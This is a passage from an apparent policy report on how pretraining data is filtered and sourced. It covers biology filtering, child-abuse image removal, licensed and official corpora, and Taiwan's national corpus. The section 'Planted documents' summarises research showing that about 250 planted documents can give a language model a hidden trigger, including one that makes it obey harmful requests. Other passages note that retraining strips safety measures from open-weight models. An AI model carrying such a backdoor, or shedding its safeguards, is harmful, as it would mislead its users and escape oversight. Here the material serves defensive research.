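Filtering works better at keeping a model from learning about a subject. O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other institutions, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They aimed to limit what the models learned about weapons-relevant biology, and measured this with a public test of related but harmless facts.

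The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the main corpus and 9% of the text for a shorter second round of training. A less strict version sent the flagged documents from the second round to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training.

On the harder form of the test, in which a model can't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of performance on unrelated subjects. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, and it usually takes only a few hundred steps of retraining to undo safety measures added after pretraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens about the missing subject.

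That is still a small amount of training, as the paper acknowledges. The filtered models could also use the missing facts when someone supplied them in the prompt, so filtering protects much less in a chatbot that searches the web. Later work casts some doubt on how long the effect of filtering lasts. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that missing information alone explains the slow relearning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering could be reversed relatively easily in models trained on protein sequences instead of prose.

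#### Filtering words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) asked whether a filter has to discard whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. One filter removed documents about medicine, while another hid only the medical words and phrases.

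An unfiltered model needed only about one thirtieth of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the largest document-filtered model, and less than one seven-thousandth to match the largest model trained with the finer filter. Both kinds of filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. Neither did noticeably worse on other subjects, except for a slight drop in biology with the finer filter. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, although the largest had only 1.8 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards.

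The researchers then taught the models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with medical words hidden refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, and refused few other questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Removing whole documents, the coarser filter, removed less knowledge and left a model that was harder to control. Rejecting an entire website is coarser still, but nobody has tested it this way.

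This looks like the reverse of the toxicity results, where unfamiliar text was harder to refuse. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily separate words it has seen from words it hasn't. Medicine has its own vocabulary, while insults mostly use ordinary words. The filtered models also struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who had removed both could not easily allow one and forbid the other.

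O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction, suggesting that filtering works better against knowledge than against tendencies. A precise fact appears in few documents, so a filter can find most of them, but a tendency such as rudeness depends on no particular fact, and a model can learn it from almost any text. This is still a hypothesis, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that filtering works better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

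If the distinction is right, it also applies to political screening. Information about a massacre or a corruption case consists of names, dates and places in a limited number of documents, which makes it more like virology than swearing. A filter could probably keep it out of a model as effectively as it keeps out virology.

None of this technically requires a government's approval, and the British institute contributed by doing research. There is a case for a legal rule about a few subjects, because a state may know better than a start-up which facts are dangerous, and developers can decline to use a voluntary filter. Such a rule would not require the state to approve the rest of the corpus.

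### Abuse images in image datasets

Datasets for image generators have contained sexual abuse images of children. Removing these images is worthwhile whatever the effect on the model, because every copy harms the victim again. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have removed such images from LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of captioned images, partly by comparing files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images.

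Removing abuse images from training data does not stop a model from generating new ones, because image models can combine things they learned separately. Child safety groups therefore recommend removing all pictures of children from any dataset that also has adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues tested this approach by filtering children out of two public datasets and training models on them from scratch. They used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse images.

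The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the images of children, so it would miss millions in a dataset of billions. Filtering made the forbidden combination somewhat harder to produce, but a user could still get it within a few attempts. If the model's weights were public, further training removed the protection altogether, even when the filtering had been perfect. The filtered models also had trouble drawing playgrounds, and drew fewer young women when asked for a "woman" or a "mother".

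A broader test gave a similar result. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that a model trained on 1.5 million web images that had all passed a safety filter still had an unsafe output rate of 23.1%. Filtering barely reduced image quality, but later training undid some of the safety gain, even when it used only safe images.

Illegal images are the only harm in this section for which the law is indispensable. Fingerprint matching needs a list of known illegal images, and only someone with legal permission to handle them can compile it. Developers can then check their own data against the list, and no official has to approve the other images.

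### Planted documents

Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can post text in the hope that a crawler collects it and a model learns from it. The attacker may want to plant a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of a corpus, which would make the largest models the safest because they train on the most text.

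*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models trained on more text did not take substantially more planted documents to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 planted documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

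The team tested mild forms of misbehaviour during pretraining, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German. In later experiments they taught finished models to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the triggers.

A large open corpus thus gets no protection from its size. A small approved corpus is not at a disadvantage either, and it has two possible strengths. Outsiders may be unable to add to it, as with a collection of court rulings, and people can check a larger part of it. If 250 of a corpus's N documents are planted and a reviewer reads 4,000 at random (the minimum for a hand check under China's standards), the chance of seeing at least one is

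1 − (1 − 250/N)⁴⁰⁰⁰.

The chance that a reviewer comes across a planted document is about 63% for a corpus of a million documents and about 0.03% for one of three billion, roughly the size of the web portion of Olmo 3's corpus. The reviewer would still have to recognise the document as planted.

Most approved corpora, however, are too small to train a model alone, so developers mix them with web text, and 250 planted web pages would presumably work just as well in the mixture. Developers also repeat small collections many times, which may increase the effect of each planted document, though the study did not test that. And if a whole country's developers rely on one corpus, a single successful attack on it reaches them all, as does anything its curators decide to insert.

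The protection comes from knowing where documents originated and who could have changed them. A nonprofit or a company can keep these records as well as a ministry can.

### Personal data

The evidence on personal data is weaker because most of it concerns what a corpus contains, not what a trained model outputs. It does show that careful selection can increase the amount of personal data in a corpus. The Pile's builders picked its 22 sources by hand, yet Longpre and colleagues found more names, addresses and emails in it than in C4, which is ordinary web text. Books had the most personal details of any source, but software that looks for names presumably counts characters in novels, so the figures overstate the risk. In C4, documents that a classifier rated as high quality had more names than average but fewer phone numbers and addresses.

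Filters for toxic text do little to remove personal data. Toxic documents in the Pile were 1.4 to 1.9 times as likely as others to contain various kinds of personal data, but C4 showed no such link. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four common filters for hateful or sexual text on sentences from Common Crawl. They then checked the sentences that passed with Llama-Guard, a Meta model that covers a wider range of harms. A third of its flags were for privacy, which none of the four filters had been built to detect.

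Developers therefore use separate tools. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates to make the model less likely to memorise passages, and scrubbing sensitive personal information from all the pretraining text. Both steps are routine, and official approval would not replace them, because court judgments and public registers contain many names and addresses. Governments can help through privacy law, which gives people a right to object, and by removing such details from records before publishing them.

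### What detoxification costs minorities

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that the methods then used to remove toxicity made models worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minorities. They traced this to the labelled examples those methods relied on. If most comments that mention gay people in such a collection are abusive, a classifier can learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse.

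The usual reply is that better classifiers solve the problem, and the best support for it comes from *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025). Stranisci and Hardmeier took sentences from Common Crawl that name people with an entry in Wikidata, an online database, and counted how many each filter removed. They grouped the people by sex and by whether their origins were Western or post-colonial, with African Americans counted as post-colonial.

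| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| A simple toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |

The word list removed text associated with women nearly twice as often as text associated with men. Perspective removed very little from any of the four groups, and at almost equal rates. The quality filter, which was not designed to remove harmful text, removed by far the most and affected men more than women.

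Perspective's losses were similar across groups partly because it flagged little text. Longpre and colleagues used the same classifier with a low cut-off and removed 39% of C4, and nobody knows whether the losses would be as equal at that setting. The test also covers only people prominent enough to be in a database, and it measures the loss of text that mentions a group rather than text written by its members.

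The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues again found that the word list performed worst. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. It flagged 99% of those about Central Americans, compared with 8% for a toxicity classifier from the Allen Institute. Two students who read a sample would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text. That figure overstates the filters' error rate because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed. The results are still poor for word lists, which China's standards also recommend.

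Text written in a minority group's dialect is harder to protect from filters than text that mentions the group. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters on web pages in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of them, including filters for toxicity, quality and language, were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language.

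That result is less damning than it sounds, partly because software had sorted the pages by dialect. When three native speakers checked similar pages from C4, they found features of African American Language in fewer than a third of those the software was most confident about. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which a good filter should remove. Some of the genuine losses were also welcome. The native speakers judged that C4's word list had removed many stereotyped or unsuitable texts, though they seldom agreed on which texts were stereotyped.

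A finer filter might further reduce the loss of harmless text. If a page of dialect contains one slur, the method that Rathi and Radford used for medicine could hide the slur and keep the rest of the page, although they did not try it on toxic text. Developers may also be able to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models, if trained for long enough, benefit even from text that the usual filters reject as low quality.

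Deas and colleagues found that most of the filters they tested were more likely to keep transcripts of everyday conversation among African Americans than song lyrics or tweets. But such transcripts are rare online, and a filter cannot keep text that was never collected, so the choice of sources may affect how a community appears in a corpus more than the choice of filter does.

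## What is missing from public-domain, openly licensed and official text?

Copyright covers almost everything people write from the moment they write it, including blog posts and forum comments. A developer who wants only text that is free to reuse has to look for exceptions. Some text is old enough that its copyright has expired, and some never had copyright, such as documents that American federal employees write as part of their jobs. Other text is released by its owners under an open licence, which is common among academics, programmers and Wikipedia editors but rare among everyone else. Selecting text by legal status therefore unintentionally favours certain authors and periods.

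### What the collections contain

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes EleutherAI's collection of almost 8 terabytes of text and code from 30 sources. Code makes up 63% of the raw collection and American patents 13%. After the team removed duplicates, badly scanned pages and poor code, 1.84 terabytes remained, and patents made up 36% of that.

To decide how often to use each source, the team then trained a small model on each of the larger sources alone and compared the scores. They found that the size of a source was a poor guide to its value. They put six copies of Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the largest set of research papers into the training mix, but only a quarter of the patents and of the documents from the US Government Publishing Office.

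Two other collections cover more languages. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, present about 2 trillion tokens that the French company Pleias gathered with support from the French culture ministry. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, started from the German part of Common Corpus and assembled 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources. Grouping the sources by kind gives these approximate shares:

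| Kind of text | Common Pile, after filtering | Common Pile, as used in training | Common Corpus | German Commons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, law and patents | 43% | 8% | 20% | 4% |
| Science and textbooks | 20% | 37% | 14% | 0.5% |
| Old books and newspapers | 7% | 2% | 44% | 80% |
| Code and talk about software | 17% | 20% | 14% | 0.7% |
| Wikis, forums, web pages, video and the rest | 13% | 33% | 7% | 14% |

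The last row comes closest to everyday writing, but the resemblance is limited. In Common Corpus, nearly half of that row is entries from the database Wikidata, which software turned into sentences such as "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". In the German Commons, most of it is YouTube subtitles. The Common Pile includes one recipe site, Foodista, which supplies about 0.01% of the training mix.

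Ordinary web pages are scarce partly because licences are hard to verify. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl archives for pages with a Creative Commons mark, the usual sign of an open licence. But the mark may apply only to a photograph on the page, so they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept those where all the content was openly licensed. This presumably excluded most personal blogs, even those with valid licences, because they were too small to be checked. About 6.9 million pages passed all the filters, compared with 3.15 billion web documents in the Olmo 3 mix.

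News is even scarcer. The Common Pile includes 20 news outlets, which together make up about 0.04% of the training mix. Most newspapers depend on selling their work, so outlets that give it away tend to have other funding and other aims. The 20 include the exiled Russian site Meduza, several fact-checkers, the Vatican's Agenzia Fides and Tasnim, an Iranian agency with ties to the Revolutionary Guards. An open licence allows developers to copy an article but doesn't show who paid for it. A government that wants models to learn its version of events can therefore release it under an open licence, where it will compete with little other news.

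Coverage of academic fields is also uneven. In the largest set of papers, which makes up 27% of the training mix, 39% concern medicine, 1.7% political science and 0.6% history. Baack and colleagues attribute the imbalance to differing publishing customs, which make open papers in the humanities and social sciences harder to collect in bulk.

Small differences in licensing rules can change what a corpus contains. KL3M, an English collection of more than a trillion tokens, excludes texts whose licences require adaptations to be shared on the same terms, in order to avoid legal claims from individual contributors. This rule excludes Wikipedia, and almost all of what remains is government documents. Gienapp and colleagues accept these licences but applied stricter standards to other material than Pleias did for Common Corpus. This reduced that corpus's German text from 112 billion tokens to 70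 billion before they added more.

### How well models trained on them perform

Kandpal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The Common Pile mix beat Common Corpus, KL3M and a smaller open collection on every test. It also beat the Pile, EleutherAI's older corpus of mixed legal status, on all but two tests. FineWeb, a popular filtered web corpus, did best on most tests. The Common Pile mix came first on exam questions and school science, but did much worse than FineWeb on three tests of common sense.

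The team then trained a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens. It beat older models of the same size and training budget, such as the first Llama, on more than half the tests, and was especially good at programming. It lagged on two of the common-sense tests, HellaSwag and PIQA. A version trained for twice as long was competitive with Llama 2, although its training data repeated some sources up to 16 times.

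These are small models by current standards, and open text may be too scarce for large ones. At about four bytes per token, the filtered Common Pile holds roughly 460 billion tokens. Alibaba trained the 2025 model Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, nearly 80 times as many.

An independent comparison is less favourable. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, trained models of four sizes on nine corpora, using the same design, settings and number of tokens for each. Six of the corpora had mixed or unspecified licences. The other three were the Common Pile mix, the English part of Common Corpus, and MixtureVitae, which adds a large amount of mathematics, reasoning and instructions, much of it machine-written, to openly licensed text. These are the scores of the largest models (1.7 billion weights, 300 billion tokens) on each test, with the educational web corpus FineWeb-Edu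 for comparison:

| Test | Task | Score from guessing | FineWeb-Edu | MixtureVitae | Common Pile mix | Common Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Continue a description of an everyday scene | 25 | 67 | 55 | 53 | 45 |
| PIQA | Pick the method that works for a practical task | 50 | 77 | 71 | 71 | 66 |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 50 | 82 | 72 | 71 | 71 |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer common-sense questions | 20 | 21 | 49 | 21 | 19 |
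| WinoGrande | Work out whom or what a sentence refers to | 50 | 62 | 59 | 60 | 56 |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage from a novel | about 0 | 56 | 49 | 54 | 49 |
| ARC, easy | School science | 25 | 77 | 72 | 63 | 61 |
| ARC, hard | School science | 25 | 48 | 41 | 36 | 32 |
| OpenBookQA | Apply elementary science | 25 | 42 | 36 | 33 | 31 |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | 25 | 26 | 39 | 27 | 25 |
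| BoolQ | Answer yes or no from a passage | 50 | 65 | 73 | 62 | 62 |
| Average | | | 57 | 56 | 50 | 47 |

Common Corpus and the Common Pile mix scored below all six corpora of mixed or unspecified licence at every model size, including the Pile, which the Common Pile mix had beaten in Kandpal and colleagues' own test. Nezhurina and colleagues trained for more than ten times as long and used different tests, either of which could explain the reversal. Kandpal and colleagues had also adjusted one training setting because it slightly improved the scores, possibly because it suited their own corpus, which repeats a lot of text.

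The Common Pile mix also lost its lead in school science, scoring 12 to 14 points below FineWeb-Edu on the two ARC tests. The builders had compared their mix with FineWeb, which is general web text, whereas FineWeb-Edu consists of pages that a classifier picked for their resemblance to teaching material. The web apparently contains plenty of good science for developers who filter for it.

#### Why the licence does not predict the score

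MixtureVitae averaged 56, one point below FineWeb-Edu and nine above Common Corpus. Corpora that rely on permissive text can therefore differ more from each other than the best of them differs from a good web corpus. MixtureVitae ranked eighth of the nine corpora with the smallest models and fourth with the largest, so testing at only one model size would have been misleading. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that licensing status alone does not predict performance, because the mixture, filtering, scale and choice of tests all matter.

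However, the near-tie depends heavily on two tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. MixtureVitae did far better than FineWeb-Edu on both, while the other three models in the table scored close to guessing. Nezhurina and colleagues think these tests are sensitive to whether a corpus contains text laid out as questions and instructions. FineWeb-Edu leads 64 to 59 on average across the other nine tests, although MixtureVitae wins on BoolQ.

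The machine-written exercises in MixtureVitae seem to have replaced some of the missing school knowledge but hardly any of the missing everyday knowledge. On the ARC tests, which cover school science, MixtureVitae beat the Common Pile mix by 5 and 9 points. On HellaSwag, PIQA and COPA, which concern everyday events, it was at most 2 points better than the Common Pile mix and remained 6 to 12 points behind FineWeb-Edu.

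Kandpal and colleagues offer an explanation for HellaSwag. They cite research which found that scores on it depend most on how well a corpus covers subjects such as personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, and they acknowledge that the Common Pile covers these poorly. A patent may describe a bicycle's gears in exhaustive detail, but someone who has just fallen off is more likely to describe the experience in a blog. (The results on CommonsenseQA can't confirm this, because FineWeb-Edu did no better than the Common Pile mix on it.)

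Pleias's own models have a similar weakness. Its 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 79.7% on a multilingual grammar test, almost the same as Google's Gemma 3 1B at 79.9%. But it scored 52.6% on choosing a sensible ending for a short story, compared with Gemma's 59.4%, and 54.1% on everyday cause and effect, compared with 59.3%. Guessing would score 50% on either of these two tests. The models differ in more than their training data, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled tests, but it fits the same pattern of fluent language with little practical knowledge.

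The Common Pile already repeats each of its openly licensed web pages six times, which limits how much more weight it can give everyday text. More blogs would help, but bloggers would first have to license them openly.

These tests show that open text can produce a capable small model, though one that is stronger in some subjects than in others. None of them measures political or cultural slant, so they don't show whether such a model is more or less slanted than one trained on the web.

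### Old text and old prejudices

Much out-of-copyright text is far older than the law requires. In most countries copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, so a developer needs to know when each author died, which nobody can establish for millions of unsigned newspaper articles. Pleias therefore assumed that an author might have lived for 70 years after publication, and added the 70 years of copyright after death. Counting back 140 years from 2024 gives a cutoff of 1884. Pleias's Spanish, Dutch, Italian, Polish and several other collections of books and newspapers include only titles published before 1884.

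The effect is visible in the mix of languages. Latin is the fifth-largest language in Common Corpus, with 36 billion tokens, about 16 times as many as Chinese and 78 times as many as Hindi. Few people speak Latin today, but European libraries have scanned many Latin books.

Historical newspapers supply 47% of the German Commons, and the largest archive among them runs from 1671 to 1994. That period includes the Nazi and East German dictatorships, though the published totals don't show how much of the text dates from those years. The corpus has more than twice as much text from debates in the historic Reichstag as from debates in today's Bundestag. Its only source of contemporary news is Wikinews, a volunteer project that supplies 0.01% of the tokens. Gienapp and colleagues warn of a "nostalgia bias" and say that adding contemporary text is paramount.

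The Common Pile is much newer. About half of it dates from 2020 or later, but so much of the raw collection is code that this figure is a poor guide to the age of its prose. Its books are either old or recent, because American books published before 1929 are out of copyright and some academic publishers now release new books under open licences, but most books from the decades between remain closed. The collection therefore includes what novelists thought of women's suffrage and what researchers now think of gender, but much less from the writers of the 1960s and 1970s who argued over how to move from the earlier views to the later ones.

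EleutherAI has tried to fill part of this gap. American publishers once had to renew their copyrights, and many did not. Baack and colleagues report that the group used a language model to read old renewal records and match them to registrations, and so identified about 500,000 books that are probably in the public domain. The model extracted titles correctly 96.6% of the time and registration numbers 97.2% of the time. It would get both wrong for about one book in a thousand if the errors were independent, but they may well not be, because a smudged form makes both harder to read. The group still has to find scans of the books, and the 2025 release of the Common Pile includes no such source.

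The obvious harm of old text is prejudice. The American newspapers in Common Corpus run from 1690 to 1963, so nearly all of them appeared under slavery or legal segregation. Langlais and colleagues expect a model trained on such text without precautions to reproduce and circulate harmful language. A web-scale corpus also contains prejudice, but it includes much text that objects to it. The people disparaged in newspapers from 1880 had little chance to reply in them.

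#### A filter for historical text

Filters made for the web work poorly on this material. The Common Pile removed toxic text with classifiers trained on modern online comments, and did not apply them to Project Gutenberg. A polite essay on racial hierarchy may contain none of the insults that such classifiers detect. Scanning errors make text even harder to classify. Pleias's software could not identify the language of 41% of short passages in one French newspaper from 1793.

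Catherine Arnett and colleagues at Pleias built Celadon, a filter for public-domain text, which they described in *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024). Langlais and colleagues report that it is a multilingual classifier with about 140 million weights, which makes it small enough to run on billions of words. It scores text separately for prejudice about race or origin, gender, religion and disability, and for violence, so a developer can treat a violent war report differently from a racist editorial. Celadon was trained on 2 million samples labelled by another model, so its standard for prejudice comes from that model's labels instead of from historians or the groups concerned.

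Gienapp and colleagues ran Celadon on a sample of the German Commons and concluded that the corpus contains very little harmful text. About 94% of paragraphs scored zero for prejudice about race or origin, and they counted the low scores of the rest as non-toxic. This is surprisingly little prejudice for a corpus made mostly of old newspapers and books. The sample took up to 10,000 paragraphs from each source regardless of its size, so at most 8% of it came from the three big newspaper archives, which make up 47% of the corpus. Gienapp and colleagues found little difference between kinds of text, which makes the sampling less likely to have missed much harmful text. Celadon may instead miss a good deal of prejudice in old German, and human readers would need to check whether it does.

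Even a good filter can remove much of an archive's text about a minority. Suppose an archive has 1,000 articles that mention the group and 600 of them are prejudiced. A filter that catches 80% of the prejudiced articles and wrongly removes 5% of the others leaves 120 prejudiced articles and 380 others. The prejudiced share falls from 60% to 24%, but half the articles about the group are gone. A developer using web data could replace them with recent writing by members of the group, but a developer limited to text whose copyright has expired has nothing to replace them with.

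Scanning also leaves gaps. Filters for scanning errors, duplicates and toxicity removed 37% of the Common Pile's pre-1929 books by volume, and cheaply printed or badly preserved works were probably affected more than well-made editions. Pleias tries to repair damaged text with a correction program built on Meta's Llama 3. On badly damaged pages the program may rewrite the text instead of correcting it, so a model whose training data is mostly undisclosed may have helped write a corpus meant to have known origins. Gienapp and colleagues decided against such correction, partly because a model might invent words or misread historical language.

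### Is copyright to blame?

In *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018), the American copyright scholar Amanda Levendowski argued that fear of lawsuits pushes developers towards "biased, low-friction data", meaning text that is easy to get and legally safe, whatever its slant. One example is old books in the public domain. Another is the Enron emails, which American regulators released after the energy company collapsed amid fraud. Researchers used them for years as a sample of ordinary correspondence, though the writers were employees of a single Texan company. Levendowski proposed that courts treat training as fair use, an American exception to copyright, so that developers could choose text for its quality and balance.

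The German Commons fits this diagnosis. Its builders wanted contemporary text but ended up with 80% old books and newspapers, because those were what they could legally share. The Common Pile is a partial answer, since open licences have added a large supply of recent science, code and reference works. Legally cautious developers are no longer limited to sources such as Victorian novels and the Enron emails. Baack and colleagues report that EleutherAI meant the corpus to rebut large AI companies' claims that they can't train good models without copyrighted text. They consider those claims self-serving, since such companies can bear the legal risk or pay for exclusive licences.

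It is less certain that fair use would fill these gaps. Many developers have trained on copyrighted web text, and their corpora still represent languages, dialects and sources unevenly. Fair use lets developers include the missing material but doesn't require them to look for it. It also can't supply text that nobody has digitised or that contracts restrict. Google has scanned a large share of the world's digitised books, but outsiders can't download them in bulk, even those Google considers out of copyright. Baack and colleagues suggest that public institutions could help by certifying which works are free to use and releasing more of them.

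In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), Javier de la Rosa and colleagues tested what copyrighted text adds by training Norwegian models with and without books and newspapers that publishers control. Adding this material tended to improve results on a range of Norwegian tests, but adding fiction seemed to make them worse. The researchers hoped that such measurements could inform a scheme for paying authors.

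Fan and colleagues, by contrast, saw almost no change in general skill when they removed news publishers from an English corpus. Language may explain the difference, since a small language has fewer copies of each article and fewer substitutes for it. If so, a rule that allows only open text would disadvantage speakers of small languages more than speakers of English. A government that wants a good model in its own small language would then have more reason to pay publishers. The Norwegian tests also measured skill, so they don't show whether copyrighted text made the models less biased.

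### What official text records

Most text from governments is a by-product of their work. Courts record the disputes that people bring to them, so a marriage enters their records when it fails. Patent offices record inventions that somebody paid to protect, and financial regulators publish the reports they require companies to file. The economic section of the German Commons consists entirely of public procurement notices, so it documents in detail what European authorities wanted to buy but contains nothing about how families manage their money.

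The mix of official text depends on how much each office publishes. Documents from the US patent office make up half of the government collection in Common Corpus and a tenth of the whole corpus. They supply about 200 billion tokens, more than 100 times as many as the United Nations' digital library.

Officials also choose the categories their documents use. In the invented dam example, official text would include the budget, the environmental assessment, the compulsory purchase notices and perhaps a court ruling. The villagers would appear as affected households or claimants, and their losses as a sum of compensation. A model trained on this text could accurately describe the procedure for moving a village without being able to describe what moving is like for the villagers.

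Copyright can keep public comments out of training data even when the government has published them. Regulations.gov, an American website, posts federal agencies' draft rules along with public comments on them. The Common Pile includes the agencies' documents from the site but not the comments, presumably because the commenters own the copyright. A model trained on this source would learn why an agency proposed a rule, but would learn what truckers or nurses thought of it only if the agency summarised their objections.

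Copyright law also affects which governments a model learns from. American federal documents are free of copyright by default, while many other countries keep rights over theirs. All the Common Pile's government and legal sources are American except for the records of British parliaments and assemblies. None come from India or Nigeria, which also conduct much of their official business in English.

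The origin of official text is usually known, its language is careful, and it can record disagreement. Parliamentary debates give the opposition's case in its own words, American court reports include dissenting opinions, and congressional hearings take evidence from outsiders. A corpus of such records would cover a wider range of argument than one drawn from ministries' press releases, but it would still leave out people who had not won a seat, hired a lawyer or been invited to testify.

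The register is also narrow. Langlais and colleagues measured the language of their six collections and found that the government text was the least varied because officials reuse fixed terms and phrases. KL3M comes closest to testing official text alone, and the model that Kandpal and colleagues trained on it did worse on every task than the one trained on the Common Pile mix. In the Common Pile itself, government, legal and patent documents made up 43% of the filtered text but 8% of the training mix, although there was no legal or political reason to exclude them.

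## What do national corpora contain, and whom do they represent?

Supporters of national corpora argue that models learn about most countries from too little text, much of it by outsiders. Most languages are nearly absent from web archives, so a model may learn about a country mainly from foreign news reports, travellers' reviews or writing from a larger neighbour. Supporters say a government can improve this by collecting what people in the country have written.

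Taiwan makes this argument with particular urgency because it shares a written language with China, which produces far more text. Taiwan uses traditional characters, while China uses simplified ones. Che-Yu Wu, an artist who founded the volunteer website Taiwan.md, estimates that traditional characters make up less than 1% of the Chinese text used to train leading models, according to 數位時代's *台灣主權AI語料庫僅1%來自民間！想讓AI懂台灣，為何這麼難？* (2026). Wu does not want models to answer "Xi Jinping" when someone in Taiwan asks who the head of state is. *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* (2025) points out that the usual rankings of languages hide the shortage, because they class Chinese as well supplied with text without separating the two scripts.

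In 台灣大紀元's *AI文化衝擊或超越抖音 台灣擴充主權語料庫拚話語權* (2026), the head of a company that uses Taiwan's national corpus warns that AI filled with foreign content could weaken local culture even more than the Chinese video app Douyin.

A model may lack facts about a country, or it may have the facts but describe them from an outsider's point of view. More local text should help with missing facts, but its effect on the point of view is less predictable because people in the same country disagree.

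### Do models know less about Taiwan?

*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 100 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set comes from 15 years of Taiwan's national examinations for civil servants and professionals. The other has 1,696 questions about everyday Taiwan, such as who designed the Weiwuying arts centre and what the metro's rules on drinking water are. The everyday set includes only questions that at least one of seven models had answered wrongly, which lowers the scores on it.

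| Model | Billions of weights | Everyday Taiwan | Examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score by any model, October 2026 | | 91.6% | 96.4% |
| Mistral Large | 675 | 74.6% | 83.4% |
| Google's Gemma 4 | 31 | 59.0% | 82.1% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8 | 27 | 59.0% | 80.1% |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 | 70 | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 3, tuned for Taiwan | 4 | 46.2% | 46.5% |
| Llama 3.2, tuned for Taiwan | 3 | 40.9% | 45.4% |
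| Guessing | | 25% | 25% |

The top score weakens the cultural argument, at least for facts, because the strongest models already know a great deal about everyday Taiwan. Models that did well on the examinations also nearly always did well on the everyday questions (a rank correlation of 0.97), so general ability predicts most of the result. Qwen, a Chinese model, tied with Google's model. If Chinese models describe Taiwan badly, a lack of everyday factual knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason.

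The small Gemma model tuned for Taiwan nearly matched a Llama model 17 times its size on everyday questions, though it was 20 points behind on the examinations. Seven Taiwan-tuned models ranked an average of 6.9 places higher for everyday knowledge than for examinations, while the other models' ranks barely changed. That average depends heavily on one model, and the median gain was three places. Several of the seven often ignored the required answer format, and the average gain rose to 15.6 places when the team read their answers more leniently. Local text therefore seems most useful to developers who can only afford a small model.

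Qwen's examination scores also varied greatly by subject. It got 97–98% on clinical medicine, which is much the same everywhere, but only 43–50% on subjects such as Taiwanese tax law and civil procedure. One would expect this gap if the model had seen little text about Taiwan's institutions. But it also failed to give a readable answer to at least a quarter of the legal questions, often because it reached its output limit before it finished reasoning, so the scores probably overstate the gap in its knowledge.

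The everyday test calls for caution for two reasons. First, Huang and Chen belong to Twinkle AI, the group that made the small Gemma model. Second, the questions come from Taiwan.md, which Wu set up partly so that companies would train their models on it. Models released in the autumn of 2026 may have learned from the same articles the questions were based on. If so, the score of 91.6% partly measures how well a volunteer website has got its content into web-scale corpora. Getting content into those corpora this way would itself be a cheap alternative to a national corpus.

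Small local models are also attractive because people in Taiwan can lose access to a foreign model overnight, however well it covers Taiwan. The Taiwanese blogger iamhlb (2026) recounts in *當 Fable 一夜被關掉* that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models without an export licence. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. The restriction ended on 30 June.

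#### Tests of viewpoint

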